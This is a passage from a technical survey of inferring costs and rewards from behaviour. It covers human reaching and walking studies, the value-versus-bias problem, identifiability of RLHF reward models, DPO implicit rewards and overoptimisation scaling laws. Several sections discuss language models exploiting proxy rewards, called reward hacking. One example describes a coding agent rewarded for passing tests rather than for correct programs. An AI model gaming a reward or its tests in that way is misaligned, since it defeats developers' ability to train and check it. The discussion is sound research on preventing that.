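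They had some reason to expect a clear answer, because in 1960 an engineer named Leonard had varied the parameters of two such models and concluded that trained operators often come close to the smallest possible mean squared error. An exception was a subject in a simulated F-80 jet, who handled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch.

The inferred weights varied widely. In the simplest task, thirteen models of people tracking different signals gave error weights from 6.8 to 507. A person who minimised one fixed objective would have the same weight every time. In harder tasks, some weights were negative, as if people wanted more error. In one set, all eight models had a negative weight on the third state variable.

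Obermayer and Muckler noticed that the negative weights came from models with no response to one of the state variables. For example, if the fitted model of a person controlling a cart with friction responds to position with gain k₁ but not to velocity, the Riccati equation gives a velocity weight of −2k₁, however strong the friction. A real person may respond to velocity, but too weakly for the fit to detect. When Obermayer and Muckler added a moderate response to the missing variable in one model, they could find a cost with no negative weights. A small simplification in the fitted model could therefore change whether a person appeared to dislike something or want it.

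They called the data inconclusive. Most conditions had only one subject, and the experimenters had usually given vague instructions to minimise error without saying how much effort should count, so different subjects may have pursued different goals.

### Reaching for a bar

Later researchers collected more data and designed experiments to separate rival cost functions. Many cost functions predict nearly the same hand path to a fixed point, so Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues asked people to reach for a vertical bar, which they could touch at any height (*Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, 2011). Twenty volunteers sat in front of the bar, closed their eyes and touched it with a fingertip. Each made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000.

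The team took eight candidate cost functions from earlier research, including mechanical energy, joint torque, neural effort and several measures of smoothness. They used a two-level search, like that of Jain and colleagues, to find the weighted sum whose optimal movement came closest to each person's average path.

For 15 of the 20 people, the best-fitting cost was essentially a mixture of mechanical energy and joint smoothness. Each person's average fitting error was between 1.7 and 6.5 cm. Two people's inferred costs contained no energy term, and their errors were 6.1 and 6.2 cm. These two had also behaved unusually, touching the bar at widely varying heights.

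Berret and colleagues next fixed a single mixture for everyone and compared it with each cost alone. Joint smoothness alone predicted the height at which people touched the bar to within about 5 cm on average, better than the mixture (8 cm) or energy alone (11 cm). The mixture predicted the shape of the path better. From two of the starting postures, the path predicted by smoothness alone bent too far one way, and the path predicted by energy alone bent too far the other.

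This comparison used the same movements that had produced the mixture, so it doesn't show that the mixture would predict a new task. Fitting the weights also favours mixtures, because adding a candidate cost can't make the best possible fit worse. In another reaching experiment, reported in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), a mixture of three costs missed the recorded paths by 5.5 cm on average. The cost based only on the arm's motion missed by 6.2 cm, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other two costs missed by 11.4 and 15.5 cm. The data were enough to reject each of those two on its own, but not to determine whether people minimise the mixture or only the motion cost.

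### Walking and balance

*An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Human Motion Modeling* (Mombaur, Laumond and Truong, 2011) applies the method to the paths people take to a target. The version of the model published in 2010 adds up five terms: walking time, the squares of the forward, sideways and turning accelerations, and the squared angle between the walker's heading and the direction of the target. *Generation of human walking paths* (Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti, 2015) reports that Mombaur's group chose the weights using 25 of its 2,040 recorded walks. Fits to a single combination of start and target gave very similar weights, which suggested that the result was stable.

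A second laboratory got very different weights. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, recorded ten people on 400 walks to a table. They refitted the same five terms with a different solver and added penalties for ending in the wrong place, facing the wrong way or still moving. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the table of weights divides each set by its weight on forward acceleration.

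| Term in the cost | Original weights | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Walking time | 0.83 | 1.97 |
| Forward acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.58 | 5.04 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.42 | less than 0.000001 |
| Facing away from the target | 4.33 | 2.50 |

Someone who read these numbers as preferences would conclude from the first fit that walkers mind turning more than stepping sideways, and from the second that they hardly mind turning at all. Maroger and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, but suggest that the change of solver or the longer walks in their experiment could explain it. They also suspect that the turning term duplicates information in the other terms, in which case the data can't determine its weight.

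The refitted model's paths were on average 0.08 m from the average human path, compared with 0.11 m for individual walkers. In the group's earlier work, a similar model with the original weights was off by about 0.2 m. But Maroger and colleagues tested the new weights on the walks they had used to fit them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other walks.

Papadopoulos and colleagues fitted a different kind of cost to about 1,000 walks by seven people. It penalises only the curvature of the path, not time or speed, and the penalty is heavier when the walker is far from the target. Their first calculation often produced negative weights, as in 1965, so they added a constraint that forbids them. They fitted each walk separately, averaged the weights and used the average to predict all the walks. Every walk contributed to the average, so this was not an independent test, though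 they regard it as validation because the average is not the best fit to any single walk.

Researchers have also used LQR to model how people keep their balance. *Characterizing the limits of human stability during motion* (2020) describes a search for the Q and R whose controller best reproduces people's control inputs as they stand up from a chair. If the search is only used to find how large a push would make someone fall, it doesn't matter which of several costs that give the same gain it finds, because stability depends on the gain. But a person may not have a single gain. According to *Humans self-organise balance control strategies on a dynamic platform* (2025), an earlier analysis by Park found that the gains change with the size of the disturbance, with people relying on their ankles for small disturbances and their hips for large ones. LQR with fixed weights uses the same gains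 for every disturbance, so one quadratic cost can't explain both responses unless the model also includes a limit, such as the largest torque an ankle can produce.

### Separating values from biases

These studies assume that people move almost optimally. That may be reasonable for a practised movement such as reaching, but people make systematic mistakes in many other decisions. An observer then has to infer both what the person wants and how they fall short of getting it from the same behaviour.

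Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into a policy and so contains all the person's biases. Suppose the observer knows the policy perfectly. At least three explanations always fit:

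- A fully rational agent gets a reward of 1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other, and picks the action with the highest reward.
- A fully anti-rational agent gets −1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other, and picks the action with the lowest reward.
- An indifferent agent wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

The same reversal works for any reward. Someone who keeps winning at chess may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be very bad at it. Both explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games can't show which is true. Observing behaviour in new environments doesn't help either. A change in the discount factor was enough to identify the rover's reward, but in that case the observer knew how the rover made decisions. A helper who wrongly believed the chess player wanted to lose would try to make them lose.

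Most people would reject the second explanation as far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations gives little reason to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given the shortest program for any explanation that fits, running its planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the list. Each of the three is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

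Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is longer than the three in the list, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers would have to include such details. This claim is a conjecture, but an explanation and its opposite would be about equally long even if it were false. That equality depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. They assume a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs.

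### Assumptions and data that can break the tie

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Even the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the anti-rational and indifferent agents. It does not rule out the fully rational agent with a reward for whatever it does, so the observer also needs an assumption about rewards, such as that chess players care about the result and not about individual moves.

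No neutral authority can supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements of what is rational differed both between and within cultures. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

Another remedy is to watch people in tasks where the observer already knows the reward. If players earn a fixed sum for every point, the observer can learn how they plan from the points they lose, then use that to interpret their choices elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that learns the planner from such examples. A second version starts by assuming that people are rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work promising. Learning from known rewards still assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, which may not hold if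 they are more careful with money than with their health.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Any model of human mistakes will be partly wrong, but some of its errors are harmless. If an observer of the rover assumes a temperature twice as high as the true one, the recovered rewards are twice as large, apart from the usual potential shaping, and the optimal policy stays the same. The error matters only if someone later adds the recovered reward to another reward that has its own scale.

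A mistake about what a person believes can be more serious. Suppose someone pushes a cart that they think has a mass of 1 kg, and minimises x₁² + x₂² + u², where x₁ is position, x₂ is velocity and u is force. Their gains on position and velocity are 1 and √3. The cart's mass is actually 2 kg. An observer who assumes the person knows this will use the Riccati equation for a 2 kg cart to infer the cost weights from the gains. The observer gets the correct position weight of 1, but a velocity weight of −1 instead of 1, and wrongly concludes that the person likes speed.

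Random errors tend to average out over many observations, but systematic ones don't. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead an observer who assumes all mistakes are random. If someone takes the slow road to work every day because they have never heard of the fast one, more days of data strengthen the observer's false conclusion that they prefer it.

Impatience can even reverse the inferred ranking of two options. Suppose a person values A at 3 and B at 10, but A is available now and B only after two steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, B is worth 2.5 to them now, so at a temperature of 1 they choose A 62 percent of the time. An observer who assumes no discounting would infer that the person values A 0.5 more than B. A robot that relied on this inference and could deliver either immediately would bring A, although the person values B more. If B still takes two steps,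 the right choice depends on whether the person's impatience is a mistake or part of what they want, and an observer can't tell which from their choices alone.

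## What preference data reveal about a reward

Fitting a reward model is another inverse problem, because developers infer the reward from raters' choices between answers. The difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described applies here too, since many combinations of values and mistakes could produce the same choices. Developers get round it by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters perceive every reward correctly apart from random errors of a fixed size. Even under that assumption, unlimited comparisons leave parts of the reward undetermined, and they leave more undetermined when the assumption is wrong.

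### An unknown offset for each prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. If we add a number c(x) to every reward for prompt x, the differences stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero level, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so more comparisons can't put the rewards for a reply to a professor and a recipe for soup on a common scale.

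In ordinary training the offset is harmless. It multiplies both the weight of every response in the KL-penalised optimum and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels. The model doesn't choose its prompt, so c(x) adds the same amount to every policy's reward. The rover's bonus on Tuesdays had no effect for a similar reason.

The offset does matter when developers use the scores in other ways. The polite and rude replies to the professor might score 1 and 0, or equally well 6 and 5. A developer who keeps only replies scoring above 3 as training examples would discard both in the first case and keep both in the second.

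Some ways of combining rewards also produce rankings that depend on an arbitrary offset. Suppose a developer scores each answer by the lower of its helpfulness and safety rewards, so that neither can make up for the other. Answer A has 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and answer B has 2 for each, so B wins by 2 to 1. Adding 5 to both safety rewards doesn't change what they predict about the raters' preferences, but now A wins by 3 to 2. If the developer had added the two rewards instead, the offset would not have affected the ranking.

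In a long conversation, the model's answer influences the user's next message, and so the next prompt. If a reward model happens to score small talk 5 points higher than tax questions, a language model trained to maximize the total score can raise that total by steering the user towards small talk. To determine this offset, developers need judgements of single answers, such as the safe-or-unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point of their cost model.

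### The scale comes from the assumed noise

Comparisons don't determine the size of a reward unit either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a more general one, in which the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s)

The number s is the noise scale. If 88 percent of raters prefer one answer, the reward gap divided by s is 2, so the gap is 2 if s = 1 and 4 if s = 2. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets the scale to 1 for simplicity, which is the usual choice. Engineers similarly fix the input weight at 1 when they recover a cost from a controller with one input.

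The choice of s affects the trained model. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. The optimal policy then picks the better answer 88 percent of the time if the developer assumed s = 1, and 98 percent of the time if s = 2. Doubling β along with s returns the figure to 88 percent, because only the ratio s/β matters. Developers who choose β by inspecting the trained model's answers therefore correct for the assumed scale automatically. They still have to account for the scale if they add a second reward with its own units, such as a penalty of 0.1 per sentence, or reuse a β that suited another reward model.

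A noise scale s that varies between prompts is harder to correct, because no single β works for all of them. Suppose the better answers to a cooking question and a medical question each have a reward 2 higher than the alternative, but the medical error is hard to spot, so s is 1 for cooking and 4 for medicine. Raters choose the better answer 88 percent of the time for cooking and 62 percent for medicine. A reward model that assumes s = 1 for both infers gaps of 2 and 0.5, so training pushes the language model much harder towards good cooking advice than towards good medical advice.

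*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce votes near 50–50. If raters' attention falls to a quarter of its level, establishing which answer is better takes about 16 times as many labels. Raters may also favour a familiar format or a particular position on the screen. Xing proves that if attention and these biases can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits the observed choices, however many there are.

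### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation relies on the formula for the optimal policy, read backwards to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Researchers call the first term the model's implicit reward, and anyone who can read both models' probabilities can compute it. In the example of the professor's email with β = 1, training raised the polite reply's probability from 0.2 to 0.40 and lowered the rude one's from 0.8 to 0.60. The implicit rewards are 0.70 and −0.30, whereas the original rewards were 1 and 0. The difference between the two replies is still 1, but both implicit rewards are lower than the originals by log Z(x), which is 0.30.

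*A-IPO* (2025) treats β log Z(x) as one possible choice of the prompt's offset. If this term is left out, the implicit reward is zero for a response whose probability did not change in training. When all the answers to a prompt are equal in quality, they all have an implicit reward of zero, whether they are excellent or terrible.

The formula assigns an implicit reward to almost any language model, even one trained badly or trained only to imitate text. Similarly, any linear policy u = −Kx is optimal for the cost (u + Kx)². The implicit reward always describes how a model differs from its reference, but it reflects the raters' preferences only if training came close to the optimum.

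The comparisons may also fail to determine the policy. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and raters compare only the first two. A trained model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 has the same loss as one with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, because both make the first response three times as likely as the second. The latter model nearly always gives the third response, which raters never compared with anything.

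### Responses that nobody compared

A separate reward model doesn't remove this problem, because it has to score the third response and the data don't determine that score. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons among a fixed list of items determine their scores up to a single constant only if they connect all the items. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, each pair's scores have their own unknown constant, even when all four answer the same prompt. With only two rated responses to a prompt, the score of any third depends on how the network generalises from similar comparisons elsewhere.

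Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn the idea of linked items into connectivity, a measure for neural networks. For each pair of candidate reward functions, they divide how strongly the training comparisons would reveal the difference between the two by how much the two differ on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all pairs. When it is low, a reward function can fit the training data well but be badly wrong on the test responses.

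They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on one, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to this general-purpose test and produced the least accurate reward models. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both good connectivity and large reward gaps. Four datasets are weak evidence for this, especially since HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracy measures agreement with that model, not with people.

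### Raters who disagree

Suppose raters compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, equally often. They prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent and B to C 88 percent. A wins both of its comparisons, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward, 1.11, compared with 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

The fit ranks B first because the fitted scores must reproduce each answer's average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher average. B wins 64 percent of its comparisons on average, A 60 percent and C 26 percent. Pooling different raters in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar credit this general result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The ranking also depends on which pairs the raters see. If nobody compared B with C, A would come first.

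At least two situations could produce these votes. In Xing's version, everyone would judge A the best answer after careful thought, but its advantages are hard to notice. In the other, 60 percent of raters put A first and 40 percent put it last, while nearly everyone prefers B to C. The language model should give A in the first situation, but B is a reasonable compromise in the second. Pooled votes can't distinguish the two. A record of who cast each vote could, because in the second situation the same people would keep rejecting A.

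No reward fits these votes exactly. Under any reward, the log-odds around a loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to zero, but here they add up to 2. Dong and colleagues give a starker case, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Three equal groups of consistent people produce this result if they rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. The best single reward gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50–50 votes.

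Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes, excluding ties. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where only sampling noise could produce cycles. The excess is statistically significant but small, and its cause is unclear because the votes combine many prompts and people. Cycles between individual answers could be more common than cycles between models.

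Dong and colleagues argue that a more detailed internal representation lets a reward model distinguish more answers but also exposes more preference cycles, which no reward can fit. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The cycles alone can't explain why error rose beyond that level, because a more detailed network can always reproduce the fit of a coarser one. Limited data or imperfect training must also have contributed.

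### Cues that happen to predict the choice

A reward model may also predict its training data well for the wrong reasons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a public dataset in which surface cues predict the preferred answer. More data from the same source would show the same correlation, so the paper proposes giving each training pair a new weight and retraining.

Reweighting requires some examples that have the cue without the quality, or the quality without the cue. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a dataset in which questions about work always receive formal answers. Raters never see an informal answer to such a question, so no one can tell from the data whether people asking about work like formality.

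They also describe a bias that depends on who does the rating. On many platforms, users rate answers to their own questions. Medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained without information about the raters learns to score jargon highly in answers to specialised questions, and may do so even when a worried patient is asking. The error would be harmless if only experts asked such questions. Developers can avoid the bias by assigning prompts to raters at random, or adjust for it by recording the relevant facts about each rater.

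Some developers build comparisons without raters by pairing each answer from a good source with one from a bad source. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two answers are drawn independently for each prompt, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. The fit is exact whether or not the reward measures quality. If a strong language model wrote the good answers and a weak one wrote the bad, the reward measures how much an answer resembles the strong model's writing, including any habits of style unrelated to correctness.

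### Adding thresholds to comparisons

A single reward per answer can't express how much people disagree about it. Some reward models therefore predict both an average r and a spread s for each answer, usually with the normal distribution. The chance of preferring the first answer then depends on

(r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)

Multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so comparisons don't determine the reward's unit. They don't determine its zero point either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

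Two thresholds are enough to determine both the average r and the spread s. Suppose an answer has an 84 percent chance of exceeding 0 and a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1. For a normal distribution, the 50 percent chance means that r = 1, and the 84 percent chance means that r is one spread above 0, so s = 1. If the chances are 69 and 50 percent, r is still 1 but is only half a spread above 0, so s = 2. Raters comparing these two answers would split evenly, and that result would not show that the second answer divides opinion more.

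In one test on a standard benchmark, reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset scored 79.4 percent with the Bradley-Terry loss, 78.7 percent with the spread added, and between 79.9 and 83.8 percent with both the spread and the thresholds added. But on a second benchmark, a threshold model trained on a different dataset scored 58.2 percent, below the 59.3 percent for Bradley-Terry.

Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in the labels, whether or not they fix the scale. The labels came from scores given by existing reward models or language-model judges, and Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The new zero and unit therefore depend on those outside scores, and any bias in the scores carries over.

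### Recovering a reward from a language model's outputs

An auditor may have a trained model but not the reward used to train it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover that reward. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted rewards that scored non-toxic outputs of the trained models above toxic outputs of the originals. The recovered rewards classified 84 and 89 percent of test sentences correctly. But they had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so the method didn't have to identify the purpose of the training.

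The absolute scores meant little. Toxic sentences averaged about 1 and non-toxic ones 11 for the smaller model, compared with about −19 and 7 for the larger one. Eight rewards from different stages of a single run classified about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some punished toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded clean text. Adding a constant can turn one kind into the other, so the difference needn't reflect different preferences, though Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because it offers a choice of plausible human preferences.

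Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a network to pick out the one answer from a tuned model among several from the model before tuning. With enough data, the network's score approaches the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the implicit reward divided by β, so an auditor who doesn't know β can't recover the scale. The recovered scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward, though correlation ignores scale. Models retrained on the recovered reward won close to half their comparisons with the original tuned models. Beigi and colleagues claim only to find a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one.

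*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) shows that one recovered reward can classify text better than another and still be further from the true reward. The paper's method gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It finds these pairs from toxicity labels or from the reward gaps alone. The last column of the table gives the distance from the true reward after removing any overall offset and scale, so lower is better.

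| Method | Classification score (F1) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight, using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight, using reward gaps alone | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a larger gap on the difficult pairs shrinks the set of possible rewards, but the smaller set may not contain the true reward. If two answers are almost equally good, requiring a large gap between them excludes the true reward. The recovered rewards were still useful for retraining. Models trained on them produced toxic text about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the standard method and 4 percent for the true reward.

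### Changing the prompts, tools and tasks

An observer could identify the rover's reward by watching the rover under two sets of dynamics, but text has only one set, because appending a token works the same way for every model and prompt. Patel and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, which removes the dynamics.

When two explanations of a model's behavior fit the old prompts equally well, new prompts can still distinguish them. If a model's careful answers have always been long, requests for a single sentence can show whether its answers are still careful when they have to be short. Patel and colleagues tested only prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, and say that understanding more fully what a model has learned would require a much larger and more varied set.

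An agent that uses tools faces real dynamics again, because the effect of a command depends on the system that runs it. Suppose developers reward a coding agent either for writing correct programs or for passing tests. The two rewards favour the same behaviour as long as the tests are sound. If someone puts a mistake in a test that makes a correct program fail, the rewards favour different programs, much as the sun and button rewards did after the rover was repaired. Changing the task can also help, for example by limiting the number of commands, which works like the rover's deadline.

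The recovery theorems assume that the agent has adapted to each set of conditions. A language model given a faulty test without further training may repeat behaviour it learned earlier, so its behaviour shows how its training generalises but not necessarily which reward it was trained on. To meet the assumption, developers would have to train copies of the model under both conditions with the same reward. The offset for each prompt would still be unknown, because none of the copies could choose its first prompt.

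## Choosing reward weights and optimisation strength for language models

A control engineer can correct a poor choice of weights by trial and error. Language-model developers also set some numbers by hand, including the KL coefficient β and, if they use several rewards, the weight on each. They may add a bonus for correct formatting or a penalty for length. But some of these rewards come from neural networks, so a disappointing model can result from a bad weight, an error in a learned reward or too much optimisation. Each of these problems needs a different correction.

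### Weights in rubrics

Explicit weights have returned with rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to grade answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually working from a reference answer, and label each criterion by importance. They chose a weight for each label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

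Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, two important ones and two optional ones, for a total weight of 3. An answer that misses only the essential criterion scores 0.67. An answer that meets only the essential criterion and one important one scores 0.57, so it ranks lower under the weighted sum.

These weights are easy to read, but they have no physical basis, unlike the limits in Bryson's rule. Their exact values may not matter much. On a set of 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8 percent, and one trained with them scored 37.2 percent. A model trained using only the essential criteria scored 34.9 percent.

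The best results overall came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. With this method, developers don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge trades off the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues regard fixed weights as easier to interpret but harder to tune.

### Normalising rewards before adding them

Rewards from different sources have different scales, so developers often subtract each reward's average over a batch of responses and divide by its standard deviation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a system that rescales two bonuses this way, then adds them to its main quality reward with weights of 0 or 0.1. The Princeton helicopter study also scaled each variable by its typical fluctuation.

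A reward's typical fluctuations change during training, and so does the effect of its weight. Suppose four of eight responses have the correct format. After normalisation, the correct ones score 1 and the others score −1. When only one of the eight fails, it scores −2.65 and the rest score 0.38. Each remaining failure now counts for more, although the weight is the same.

The training signal also depends on whether developers normalise rewards before or after adding them. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information when the reward is a sum. Suppose two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one response passes one test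 and the other passes none, their normalised rewards are 0.71 and −0.71. They are the same if the first response passes both tests and the other still passes none. Normalising the reward for each test separately and then adding the results gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the first response passes both.

Normalising the weighted sum of rewards can cancel a weight. Suppose every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, and the answers differ only in format. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same result whether the format weight is 1 or 0.1, so the model learns formatting at full strength. GDPO avoids this by normalising each reward separately before applying the weights. But Liu and colleagues found that if one aim is much easier than another, a model may still concentrate on the easy one despite a large difference in weights. They recommend counting the easy reward only when the hard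 one reaches a threshold, which resembles the ranked aims in predictive control. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar combination for an image generator, with separate normalisation, rewards that apply only to certain prompts and a veto against reward hacking.

Adding correlated rewards causes another difficulty, because the sum counts whatever they share more than once. Suppose two normalised rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) shows how to calculate the weights on the corresponding uncorrelated components. In this example those weights are 0.80 and 0.54, so an intended ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 1.5 to 1.

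The method applies the chosen weights to the uncorrelated components instead. In this example, this is equivalent to weighting the original rewards by 1.04 and −0.30, so training would push the second reward down. The same thing happened in a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards. A developer who wants the second reward to count a little would be better off with the distorted ratio than with this correction.

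Developers can also pass a reward through a curve that levels off, such as the logistic function, before adding it to others. Raising a score from 0 to 1 then adds 0.23 to the total, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03, so training concentrates on improving weak answers. But a reward learned from comparisons has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and the curve makes this otherwise harmless offset affect how much an improvement counts.

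### Overoptimisation curves

Even with well-chosen weights, developers have to decide how hard to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the classic measurements of how this choice affects quality, made at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's outputs.

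They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

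reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. The gain returns to zero at four times that KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL.

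Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger KL. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. On this evidence, β mainly sets where on the curve training settles, and developers need some measure of true quality to find the peak.

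Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

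Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the quality of responses has a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the gain, in standard deviations of quality, is at most

√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

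where p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The first limit has a simple explanation. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and best-of-n sampling has a KL of about log n. The second limit arises because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses.

The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p = 1, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain only from 3.9 to 5.4.

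Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0 percent, too small a difference to tell which is right. The results do rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a language model, so the rule still needs a test with reinforcement learning.

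### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits the damage from reward errors only if very large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

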